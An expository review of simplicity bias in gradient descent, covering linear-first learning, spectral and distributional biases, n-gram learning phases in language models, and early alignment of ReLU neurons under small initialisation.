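# Simplicity Bias in Gradient Descent and Learning Beyond Linear Functions

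## Networks, gradient descent and what counts as a simple function

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction using adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent is the standard way to set the weights. It starts from random values, measures the error on a set of labelled examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Modern networks often have more weights than there are examples, so many settings fit the examples perfectly but give different predictions for inputs outside the training set. Gradient descent ends at one of these settings, and is more likely to reach some than others.

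Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach simple functions when more complex ones fit the training data equally well. For example, a network that could learn an intricate border between two classes may instead learn a nearly straight one. Simplicity bias is one kind of implicit bias, which is any preference among equally well-fitting solutions that comes from the training algorithm rather than from an explicit penalty. This bias may partly explain why large networks predict well on new data, but it can also make a network rely on a crude cue when a better one is available.

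### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard image networks with their usual settings. An Inception network, trained without any explicit safeguard against overfitting, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

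According to classical learning theory, if a class of functions is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training data is evidence that the model will also predict well on new data. This argument does not apply when the same network can also fit noise. Explicit safeguards do not explain the network's good predictions either, since a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the images raised Inception's test accuracy on the true labels only to 89.05%.

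Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. The construction projects the inputs onto a single direction, so that they fall at different places along a line, and gives each input a neuron that switches on just before it. Setting the neurons' output weights in order from left to right then fits each input's label without changing the network's output on earlier inputs. Many perfect fits therefore predict badly. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) argue in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* that good predictions must then depend on the particular algorithm and its starting point.

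Ordinary training can reach the worse solutions too, even with correct labels. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of the starting weights. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, training accuracy stayed above 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. A well-tuned procedure with a higher learning rate, momentum, a weight penalty and altered copies of the images removed the difference and reached 94.2%. So the bias toward good solutions depends on the whole training procedure, not on gradient descent alone.

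### The models and the training procedure

Take inputs x with d coordinates and labels y equal to +1 or −1. A linear classifier labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its coordinates, w·x + b. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label switches, is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat hyperplane in more. A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

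and predicts the sign of f(x). Each neuron outputs zero on one side of a hyperplane and rises linearly on the other. The neurons together cut the input space into regions, f is linear within each region, and the decision boundary consists of flat pieces that can bend where regions meet. The word "feature" has two uses in this literature: a property of the input from which one can predict the label, and the response of a neuron that encodes such a property.

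A loss function turns errors into a number to minimise. The squared loss on one example is ½(f(x) − y)², and the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). The squared loss is zero once the output equals the label, so the weights can stop changing. The logistic loss never reaches zero, and once the network classifies every example correctly, scaling up the weights lowers the loss further. The weights therefore keep growing, and their direction is what matters in the long run.

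Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so the weights θ follow the equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where L is the total loss. Many theorems are about gradient flow because a smooth path is easier to analyse, while most experiments use SGD. Many of the theorems also assume a small initialisation, with starting weights so small that the network's initial output is close to zero.

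The margin measures how far a classifier is from misclassifying any of its training examples. For a linear classifier, it is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, which equals the smallest value of y(w·x + b)/‖w‖ over the examples. For the two-layer network, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c², so the usual normalised margin is the smallest y f(x) divided by the squared length of the weight vector. This margin is not simply a distance in input space.

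Linear models show how gradient descent can favour some solutions without being designed to. Suppose f(x) = w·x has more weights than there are training examples, and gradient descent minimises the squared loss starting from w = 0. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so w remains a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one perfectly fitting w has that form, and it is the shortest, because any other perfect fit adds a component perpendicular to all the training inputs, which lengthens w without changing any training prediction. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, with the logistic loss and data that a hyperplane can separate, the direction of w converges to the one with the largest margin.

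Some networks behave almost like linear models during training. If the weights hardly move from their starting values θ₀, then

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

and the right-hand side is linear in the weights, over features that the random start has already fixed. This is the kernel regime, which some authors call lazy training. The name comes from the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), which determines how a step on one example changes the prediction on another. The fixed features can be highly non-linear in x, so a network in the kernel regime need not have a flat decision boundary. Feature learning is the alternative, in which training changes what the hidden neurons respond to.

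In very wide networks, the scale of the starting weights largely determines whether training falls in the kernel regime or the feature-learning regime. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes the result of training with logistic loss in each regime. In the kernel regime, the network tends towards the largest margin among functions built from the fixed features. With feature learning, if gradient flow converges, it reaches the largest margin over all possible arrangements of neurons. These two optimisation problems can have different solutions on the same data.

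### Several meanings of "simple"

The most concrete notion of simplicity is geometric. A function is simple if its decision boundary is flat or if it has few linear pieces. The linear classifier is the simplest by this measure, which is why so much of the research uses it as a reference point. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* that counts of linear regions are hard to estimate for large networks and depend on the architecture. They instead follow the network's output along straight lines between pairs of data points, fit polynomials to it, and average the degrees, weighted by the coefficients.

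Another family of measures uses Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves. Lower-frequency waves count as simpler. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high ones had larger amplitudes. This tendency is called spectral bias or frequency bias. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), the time a very wide shallow network takes to learn frequency k grows as k².

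*Spectral methods* (2026) explains the effect using the neural tangent kernel. Under gradient flow with squared loss, the part of the training error that lies along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix shrinks as exp(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. Where low-frequency waves have the large eigenvalues, the network learns them quickly. This explanation holds only while the kernel stays roughly constant. The effect is also less uniform in real image classifiers. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found in *Spectral Bias in Practice* that changes which improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 tend to raise the frequency of the learned function overall but lower it close to the examples.

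For inputs made of bits, researchers usually measure sensitivity, which is the number of single bits whose flip changes the output, averaged over all inputs. Sensitivity is a discrete counterpart of smoothness, and according to *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), sensitivity measures are polynomially related to other standard measures, such as the depth of a decision tree. For images, one can instead measure the total variation of the output as one picture blends into another, but this can miss a change in simplicity bias that shows up in another measure. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) smoothed the neurons of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The total variation stayed at 0.31 or 0.32, while the ratio of sensitivity to coarse image content over sensitivity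 to fine detail rose from 1.59 to 2.42, indicating a stronger simplicity bias.

By the description-length measure, a function is simple if it has a short description. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the length of a rule's description to the length needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. A complicated rule reduces the total only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to save more length than the rule adds. Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network's function in general, so experimenters use a practical compression program instead, as *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) did for networks with random weights. In those untrained networks, compressibility, frequency and polynomial order were closely correlated.

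Finally, low rank means only a few directions matter. The effective rank in *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) measures how evenly a matrix's magnitude is spread across its singular values, and one can apply such a measure to a network's weights or internal representations. Morwani and colleagues apply the same idea to inputs. They call a network simple if its output depends almost entirely on a few directions of the input, so that replacing the other components with those of another example barely changes the output.

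These notions can rank the same two functions in opposite orders. On seven bits, majority outputs 1 when at least four bits are 1. It is a linear classifier because it compares the sum of the bits with 3.5. Flipping one bit changes the output only when the sum is 3 or 4, which covers 70 of the 128 inputs, and each of those inputs has four bits whose flip changes the output. By the formula in Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, the average sensitivity is 70 × 4/128, or about 2.19. The XOR of the first two bits depends only on whether they agree, so every input has exactly two bits whose flip changes the output. Its average sensitivity is therefore 2, lower than majority's, even though no linear classifier computes it. The parity of all seven bits, which depends on whether the number of ones is even, takes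 one short line to describe but has the highest possible average sensitivity, 7.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) stresses another weakness of description length. It depends on the language used, so a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Counting parameters does not solve the problem. The sine curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α, yet as a class they can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore has a definite meaning only if it specifies a measure of simplicity.

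### Structured distributions

Nearly all theorems about what gradient descent learns assume that the inputs come from a structured distribution, meaning one with stated regularities, such as clusters or independent coordinates, that the proof relies on. Four kinds of structured distribution are common in these theorems.

- Linearly separable data: some hyperplane has all the positive examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other.
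- XOR clusters: four clouds of points sit at the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a label.
- Slabs: along one coordinate the two classes alternate in parallel bands, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate needs several thresholds.
- Sparse parities: the inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of k hidden coordinates.

The experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) use data with features of different complexity, each sufficient on its own to predict the label, to find out which one a network uses. Morwani and colleagues prove their main theorem for data whose coordinates are independent given the label, where a single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes and other coordinates need a non-linear rule. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*,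 exactly identify the features learned from data with an XOR-like pattern.

### First, last and on new data

Researchers who study simplicity bias ask what a network learns first, what function it computes when training ends, and whether that function predicts well on new inputs. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, but they are easy to confuse because authors use the same terms differently. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, use "simplicity bias" for the order of learning and "implicit bias" for the choice among functions that fit the training data perfectly, while other authors use "simplicity bias" for both.

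In an experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, a network learned a simple function first but did not end with one. They added high-frequency noise to the training targets for two classes of handwritten digits. Around the 200th iteration, the network's output on these digits came closest to the clean targets, which were not used in training. As it went on to fit the noise, its error against the clean targets rose while its error against the noisy ones kept falling.

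Nakkiran and colleagues found that a linear classifier explains most of a network's success early in training, but they warn that the network's decision boundary may still be very complex. Two classifiers can agree on nearly all the data and still differ greatly on inputs that lie between the examples.

Classical theory links simplicity to good predictions on new data, but it concerns the simplicity of the class of functions that the algorithm can return. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of the individual function it returns. Some bounds give better guarantees for networks that compress well, but they are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code. This is an assumption about the problem, and real data can violate it. The simplest rule that fits may rely on a spurious feature, which predicts the label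 in training but may not do so elsewhere. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that as the training set grew, networks moved from one feature to another in the same order as an ideal compressor. Their theory describes the compressor as moving from simple spurious shortcuts to more complex features.

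## Trained networks match a linear classifier first

A network and a linear classifier with the same accuracy may have learned different rules, since each may classify different inputs correctly. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues at Harvard introduced a measure of how much of a network's performance a linear classifier accounts for, and tracked it during training.

### Four tasks and a measure of shared success

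The study used four tasks with two labels each:

- Digits: tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using a collection called MNIST.
- Animals and objects: tell four of the animal classes in CIFAR-10 from its four object classes.
- First five and last five: tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. The split is arbitrary and puts cats and dogs on opposite sides, as well as automobiles and trucks.
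- Sinusoid: label a random point with 100 coordinates by the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), where w and w′ are perpendicular. The first term is a linear rule, and the second bends the boundary into a wave.

For the image tasks, the group trained a network with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. For the sinusoid, they trained a fully connected ReLU network with 256 neurons in each of its two layers. They used plain SGD without a weight penalty or any other explicit regularization, and kept the steps small to make the early phase visible. They ran every experiment ten times from random starting weights.

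Write F for the network's answer on a random input, L for the linear classifier's answer and Y for the true label. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing F reduces the uncertainty about Y. The conditional mutual information I(F;Y|L) is the further reduction that F provides once L is known. The performance correlation is the difference between them:

$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

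Suppose that the two labels are equally common and that F and L are each right 80% of the time, whichever the label. Seeing F reduces the uncertainty about Y from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so I(F;Y) is about 0.278 bits. Suppose also that, given the label, the two classifiers make their errors independently. They agree on 68% of inputs (0.8² + 0.2²), and when they agree they are right 94% of the time, which provides 0.677 bits. When they disagree, they provide no information about Y. Together they provide 0.68 × 0.677, or about 0.461 bits. L alone provides 0.278 of these, so F adds 0.182. The performance correlation is 0.278 − 0.182, or about 0.096 bits, which is 34% of F's success. If F and L were identical, F would add nothing, and the performance correlation would be the full 0.278 bits.

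A simple count of how often F and L agree would be less informative. If a network copies L but flips its answer at random on one input in ten, the two agree on only 90% of inputs, but the network's answers contain no information about the label beyond what L provides. The performance correlation therefore attributes all of the network's success to L. The measure can be negative, for instance when the label is the XOR of F and L, so that neither predicts it alone but together they determine it. This does not happen when both classifiers do well on test data.

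### How much the linear classifier explains

Let T₀ be the first training step at which the network is as informative about the labels as the linear classifier. Until T₀, the performance correlation stayed close to the network's mutual information with the labels, so a linear classifier could account for most of the early progress. After T₀, the network kept improving, while the performance correlation levelled off near I(L;Y) and stayed there even when training continued until the network fitted the whole training set. The later gains came from non-linear structure, and the network kept what the linear classifier got right.

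Any two accurate classifiers are right on many of the same inputs, so Nakkiran and colleagues also calculated how much of the network's performance is shared with a random classifier that is as informative as the linear one but whose errors don't depend on the input. The table gives the shared amount for both classifiers at T₀, as a fraction of the network's mutual information with the labels.

| Task | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random classifier |
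|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | about 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Animals and objects | about 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| First five and last five | about 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Sinusoid | about 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

These figures come from the study's appendix. The main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the first-five task, but the appendix is almost certainly right. Two classifiers that are 58% accurate and make independent errors share only about 2.5% of their information, which is close to the appendix's 0.02.

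At T₀, the chosen linear classifier leaves a fifth to a quarter of the network's success unexplained, so "linear first" is an approximation. The contrast with the random classifier is weakest for the digits, because classifiers that are 87% accurate agree on most images whatever they have learned. The contrast is strongest for the first-five task, but that comparison favours the linear classifier. Many linear classifiers do about equally well on the task, so the group fitted theirs to the network's own predictions at T₀, which they did not do for the random classifier. Still, the fit could succeed only because the network's predictions on these images were close to those of some linear rule.

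The same method works with simple models that are not linear. The group used SGD with momentum to train an 18-layer network to more than 90% accuracy on the first-five task, then compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, each trained to imitate the finished large network. The large network's performance correlation with the two-layer model levelled off first, followed by its correlation with the four-layer and six-layer models. At the corresponding T₀, the share explained was 0.68 for the two-layer model and 0.72 for the six-layer model, against 0.20 and 0.40 for random classifiers of equal accuracy. The phases were less distinct for the four-layer and six-layer models than for the simpler ones. This may be because the number of layers is only a rough measure of complexity, or because the imitations were not the best possible models of their size.

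### Why the boundary need not be straight

The performance correlation reflects how the two classifiers' successes overlap, only on inputs that the data distribution produces, and not the shape of the decision boundary. In a small demonstration, Nakkiran and colleagues drew points that lay almost along a line in the plane, labelled them with a linear classifier and made 10% of the labels wrong. After a few hundred steps of SGD, a three-layer network agreed closely with the linear classifier on the data, but its decision boundary was strongly curved elsewhere.

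When they spread the points evenly in all directions instead, the boundary became straighter early in training and bent later, as the network began to fit the wrong labels. So whether early agreement comes with a straight boundary depends partly on how much of the input space the data cover. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so experiments on them reveal little about the boundary as a whole.

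### Keeping a simple rule while fitting noise

The study's theorem describes a case in which, at the end of training, SGD's model fits every noisy label and still predicts as well as possible on new data. The model is a linear classifier trained with squared loss, so the theorem does not explain why a non-linear network starts out nearly linear. In the theorem, a "simple" rule is one that uses a single coordinate.

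Each input has d coordinates. The first equals the label, +1 or −1, except in a fraction p of cases, where it has the opposite sign. One other coordinate, chosen at random, equals 1, and the rest are 0. The number of examples n is much smaller than √d, so with high probability no two training examples share a randomly chosen coordinate. The classifier can therefore memorise each example through the weight on that example's randomly chosen coordinate. Some classifiers that do this reach 100% training accuracy but are right on at most half of new inputs.

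The theorem states that SGD avoids these bad solutions if the starting weight on the first coordinate is not extremely negative (at least −n^0.99) and every other starting weight is smaller in size than 1 − 2p by a fixed amount. Then, with high probability, training accuracy approaches 1 and accuracy on new data approaches 1 − p. No classifier can do better on new data, because the extra coordinates carry no information about the label.

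As with the linear models described earlier, SGD only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weight on a coordinate that never appears in training keeps its starting value. The first coordinate appears in every example, and its weight settles near 1 − 2p, the average agreement between that coordinate and the label. The classifier memorises the noise by using the weights on the training examples' own extra coordinates to correct the remaining error. If the weights start at zero, an example whose first coordinate is right needs a correction of about 2p, and one whose first coordinate is wrong needs about 2 − 2p. A new input almost never uses these memorised corrections, because its extra coordinate is almost always absent from the training set. Its output is then about 1 − 2p times its first coordinate, plus a starting weight too small to change the sign.

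The condition on the starting weights matters in real networks too. Nakkiran and colleagues compared two starting points for a three-layer network, each with 88% accuracy on the same noisy training set. They reached the first by running SGD for 100 steps from random weights, and the second by making the network fit additional examples with random labels. Training from the second starting point fitted the noisy data but did not improve accuracy on new data. SGD can therefore keep a bad rule as well as a good one, and the early linear phase is useful because it provides a good starting point for later training.

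### Means and covariances before finer structure

Four years later, Refinetti and colleagues asked which properties of the data a network uses at each stage of training, rather than how complex its function is. The lowest-order statistics of a class of images are its means, such as the average brightness of each pixel. Next are the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at a time and are needed to describe sharp edges and shapes. They hypothesized that SGD makes a classifier use low-order statistics first and higher-order ones later, and called this the distributional simplicity bias.

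They began with a single neuron that has to separate two classes lying in two rectangles. By expanding the neuron's response in powers of its weighted input, they could follow gradient flow stage by stage. The weights first turn towards the difference between the class means,

$$w \propto \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

and then towards Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule that also takes the covariance Σ within each class into account:

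$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Finally, fourth-order statistics rotate the weights towards the boundary that separates the rectangles perfectly. The neuron's decision boundary stays straight through all of these stages, so the distributional bias is distinct from the progression from linear to non-linear rules.

The expansion is hard to extend to deeper networks, so the group tested those by experiment. They made "clones" of CIFAR-10 that reproduce only some of its statistics. In the crudest relevant clone, the images of each class came from a Gaussian distribution with the correct mean and covariance but no higher-order structure. Two others used image generators, one better than the other. The group then trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on each dataset from the same starting weights, and tested each trained network on real CIFAR-10 images.

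The copy trained on Gaussian images matched the test accuracy of the copy trained on real photographs for about 50 steps. The copies trained on the two generators' images matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. For roughly the first 50 steps, therefore, training on photographs gave no better accuracy than training on blurry noise with the same means and covariances. The order was the same in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, whose starting weights were large and strongly correlated, so the order does not require small random starting weights.

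Two networks can have the same accuracy without making the same predictions, and these experiments used only CIFAR-10. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training modern image networks on real photographs and testing them on altered or artificial ones. In one test, they edited the images of one class so that their means and covariances matched those of another. A network that ignored the edit would almost never choose the second class. After about 1,000 training steps, ConvNeXt networks assigned over 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the second class, compared with 10% for random guessing.

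This sensitivity faded, and by the end of training, accuracy on artificial images with only low-order structure had often fallen below chance. This is compatible with the finding that networks retain their early linear rule, because Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether a network still classifies the same real images correctly. A network can do that in a new way and no longer respond to means and covariances when an image contains nothing else.

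### The best constant output

Giving the same output for every input is an even simpler rule than a linear classifier. For squared loss, the best constant output is the average of the training labels. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks move towards this constant output before they distinguish between inputs.

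Their task had eight kinds of input, each with several correct labels arranged in a three-level hierarchy. Some labels are more common than others, so the average answer is not uniform, and a network that gives it for every input can be recognised. The group measured three signs of this behaviour. Early in training, the network's outputs changed by the same amount for every input. At each level of the hierarchy, the rate at which it correctly rejected wrong labels approached the rate that the constant answer would give. The distance between its average output and the best constant output fell close to zero, then rose again as the network learned the task. Convolutional networks showed these signs on versions of the task built from MNIST digits, and the group replicated the results with CIFAR-10, photographs of faces and other loss functions.

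The explanation is exact for a two-layer linear network with small starting weights. Such a network learns the relation between inputs and labels as a set of separate patterns. The strength a of each pattern follows an S-shaped curve,

$$a(t) = \frac{s/d}{1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

where s measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to labels, d is its strength in the inputs alone, a₀ is its starting strength and τ sets the time scale. A larger s means faster learning. Adding a bias term, the constant b in a neuron's weighted sum, is equivalent to giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. This strengthens the pattern that links the average input to the average label, even if the bias itself starts at zero. The group proved that, for data with a suitable symmetry, this pattern has the largest s of all, so the network learns it first.

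Even without bias terms, convolutional networks also moved towards the constant answer on ordinary MNIST digits. Ordinary images all resemble one another to some extent, and what they share acts as the extra coordinate. The effect disappeared when each class of digit was placed in a separate region of a larger image, so that different classes shared no pixels. People who learned a version of the task over three days, matching pictures of planets to plants, showed a similar early preference for frequent labels, but the experiment could not determine whether the cause was the same.

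The performance correlation cannot detect this phase, because a constant answer has no mutual information with the label. When the two labels are equally common, as in most of the Harvard tasks, the best constant answer also favors neither label. So the two findings are consistent, and the network learns the constant answer before the linear one.

### Tests on language models and image generators

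A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the preceding text. If it ignores that text, its best prediction is each word's frequency in the training text. It can predict slightly better by also using the previous word, which requires the frequencies of word pairs, or bigrams. Using more of the preceding words requires the frequencies of trigrams and longer n-grams (sequences of n words). Belrose and colleagues proved that when one represents text as vectors, n-gram frequencies correspond exactly to means, covariances and higher-order statistics. The distributional simplicity bias therefore predicts that language models will match single-word frequencies first, then bigrams, then longer sequences.

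In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied more than 1,400 training snapshots of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For words in sentences that were absent from the training data, they compared each model's predicted probability with the n-gram probability from its own training text, for n from 1 to 5. During training, the correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with longer n-grams in order of length. As the correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, and they fell further in larger models. The researchers also trained models with three architectures (transformer, Mamba and RWKV) on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of these models had a correlation of at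 least 0.93.

Language models also appear to retain their early bigram rule in a form that researchers can isolate. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained transformers for a small set of weights that predicts like a bigram model when all the other weights are zero. In a model with a billion parameters, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the word embeddings made predictions that had a correlation of 0.959 with true bigram predictions. These subnetworks matched bigram predictions most closely more than 2,000 training steps after the full model did, and they persisted to the end of training. Removing them badly damaged the full model's predictions. These results call for some caution because the search is itself a form of training, and it found bigram-like subnetworks even in models with random weights, though with lower correlations.

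Two studies from 2026 extend the findings on images. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* reports that image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures rely only on correlations between pairs of pixels for the first part of training. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* splits images into waves. When the statistics of an image patch are the same at every position, the amplitudes of the waves determine the pairwise correlations, and only their phases encode higher-order structure. Networks learned to use the amplitudes first and the phases later.

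Most of this evidence comes from tracking models as they train on ordinary data, but a stronger test is to change the data. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes a test that gives every class the same mean and covariance, so a network has to use higher-order statistics from the start. But this edit can add new information about the class to those statistics. In some cases, networks trained for many epochs learned to use this information and reached a lower loss than on the original data. For language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers rarely make controlled changes to training data at realistic scale because doing so is expensive.

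It is therefore still unclear how far the order of learning reflects a preference for simplicity itself. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that networks may just learn whatever patterns occur disproportionately often in their training data. In natural images and text, low-order statistics and low frequencies may happen to describe those patterns well.

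## How small starting weights lead neurons into a few directions

When a two-layer ReLU network starts from very small weights, the first phase of training is simple enough to derive from the gradient. In this phase, called early alignment, the neurons turn towards a few directions that depend on the data, while their weights stay so small that the network's output is close to zero. On some datasets these directions all lie on one line, and the network then acts as a linear classifier even though it could express far more complicated rules.

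### The motion of a single neuron

Give every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, so that the biases become ordinary weights. Let the loss be the average over n training examples. Under gradient flow, a neuron with input weights w and output weight a moves according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,D, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = w \cdot D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k:\; w\cdot x_k > 0} g_k\, x_k$$

The sum runs over the examples on which the neuron is active, and g_k measures how strongly the loss pushes the output up on example k. For the squared loss, g_k is the remaining error y_k − f(x_k). For the logistic loss, it is y_k/(1 + exp(y_k f(x_k))). While the output is close to zero, these are approximately y_k and y_k/2, so up to a constant factor

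$$D(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k:\; w\cdot x_k > 0} y_k\, x_k$$

The formula no longer includes the other neurons, so each neuron moves independently. D(w) depends on w only through the set of active examples, so it stays the same until the neuron switches on or off for some example. A neuron with a positive output weight moves towards the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. A neuron with a negative output weight does the opposite.

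To see why directions change faster than lengths, note that a² and ‖w‖² grow at the same rate, 2a(w·D), so their difference never changes. Suppose that |a| = ‖w‖ at the start, which theorists call a balanced initialisation. The two sizes then stay equal, and a keeps its sign, s. Write r for the neuron's length ‖w‖ and u for its direction w/r. The equations become

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = s\,r\,(u \cdot D), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = s\,\bigl(D - (u\cdot D)\,u\bigr)$$

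The length r does not appear in the equation for the direction. A neuron a thousand times shorter moves a thousand times more slowly, but it has to move only a thousandth as far to turn through the same angle. Its length grows at most exponentially, so from a starting length ε it takes a time of order log(1/ε) to become large enough to affect the output. A smaller ε therefore gives the neurons more time to turn before they grow.

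The direction equation describes a climb on the unit sphere. The height is

$$G(u) = u \cdot D(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k y_k \max(0,\; u\cdot x_k)$$

which measures how well the neuron's response agrees with the labels. Neurons with positive output weights climb towards maxima of G, and neurons with negative ones descend towards minima. At these points D(u) lies along u or directly opposite to it, so the neuron stops turning and only changes in length.

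### Four points that produce a linear network

Suppose there are two positive examples at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and two negative ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the neurons have no bias. The points (2, 1) and (−2, −1) are opposite each other, so a neuron is active on exactly one of them unless its weight vector w is perpendicular to both. Their labels are also opposite, so either point contributes the same vector, yx = (2, 1), when the neuron is active on it. Likewise, the other two points contribute (2, −1). The sum is (4, 0), and dividing by the four examples gives D(w) = (1, 0) for every w except those on the two lines perpendicular to the examples.

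The equations of motion are now dw₁/dt = a, da/dt = w₁ and dw₂/dt = 0. The first coordinate grows exponentially while the second keeps its tiny starting value. Every neuron with a positive output weight therefore turns towards (1, 0), and every one with a negative output weight turns towards (−1, 0), unless it starts out pointing in exactly the opposite direction.

A neuron that starts at a right angle to the horizontal axis with length 10⁻⁶ is within 0.8 degrees of the axis at time 5, when its length is still only about 7 × 10⁻⁵. It would take until about time 14.5 to reach length 1. By the time the neurons are large enough to matter, the network has the form

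$$f(x) = A\max(0,\, x_1) - B\max(0,\, -x_1)$$

where A and B are the combined strengths of the two groups. The predicted label is the sign of x₁ whatever the two strengths are, so the decision boundary is a straight line. With squared loss, training ends when A and B both equal ½, and the function itself is then linear, f(x) = x₁/2. Extra neurons make no difference to this outcome, as long as the network has at least one of each sign.

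The same argument works whenever every training example (x, y) has a mirror image (−x, −y). Each neuron is active on one member of every pair, so D(w) is the same for every neuron: half the average of yx over the training set. Without this symmetry, D(w) varies with the direction of w, and G can have several maxima and minima.

### What is known for other data

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) introduced this idea in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. They grouped the possible weight vectors into sectors by which examples they are active on, and showed that neurons converge to the strict local maxima and minima of G, which they called extremal vectors. A sector contains at most one such direction, and many contain none. In the limit of vanishing starting weights, a given training set can therefore lead to only finitely many final functions, however wide the network is.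 If K training inputs lie on a line, each of these functions is piecewise linear with at most 2K + 1 kinks.

In one of their experiments, a network with 200 hidden neurons had to pass through five points whose heights alternated between 1 and 0. It usually joined the points with straight segments when the starting weights were small, but it gave a much more irregular curve when they were larger.

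The 2018 argument takes the limit as the starting weights go to zero. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, point out that it therefore does not bound the error when the weights are small but not zero, or show that alignment finishes before the neurons grow. They do both for classification data in which any two inputs have a positive inner product if their labels match and a negative one if they differ. The smallest absolute cosine between any two inputs, written μ, is 3/5 in the four-point example.

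Under these conditions, the neurons finish aligning within a time of order log n/√μ. Every neuron with a positive output weight that starts active on at least one positive example ends up active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The same holds for neurons with negative output weights, with the two classes swapped. The remaining neurons may become inactive on the whole training set, after which their weights stay fixed. If each class has at least one neuron, the loss then falls towards zero at a rate of 1/t. The stable rank of the first-layer weights, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, ends at 2 or less.

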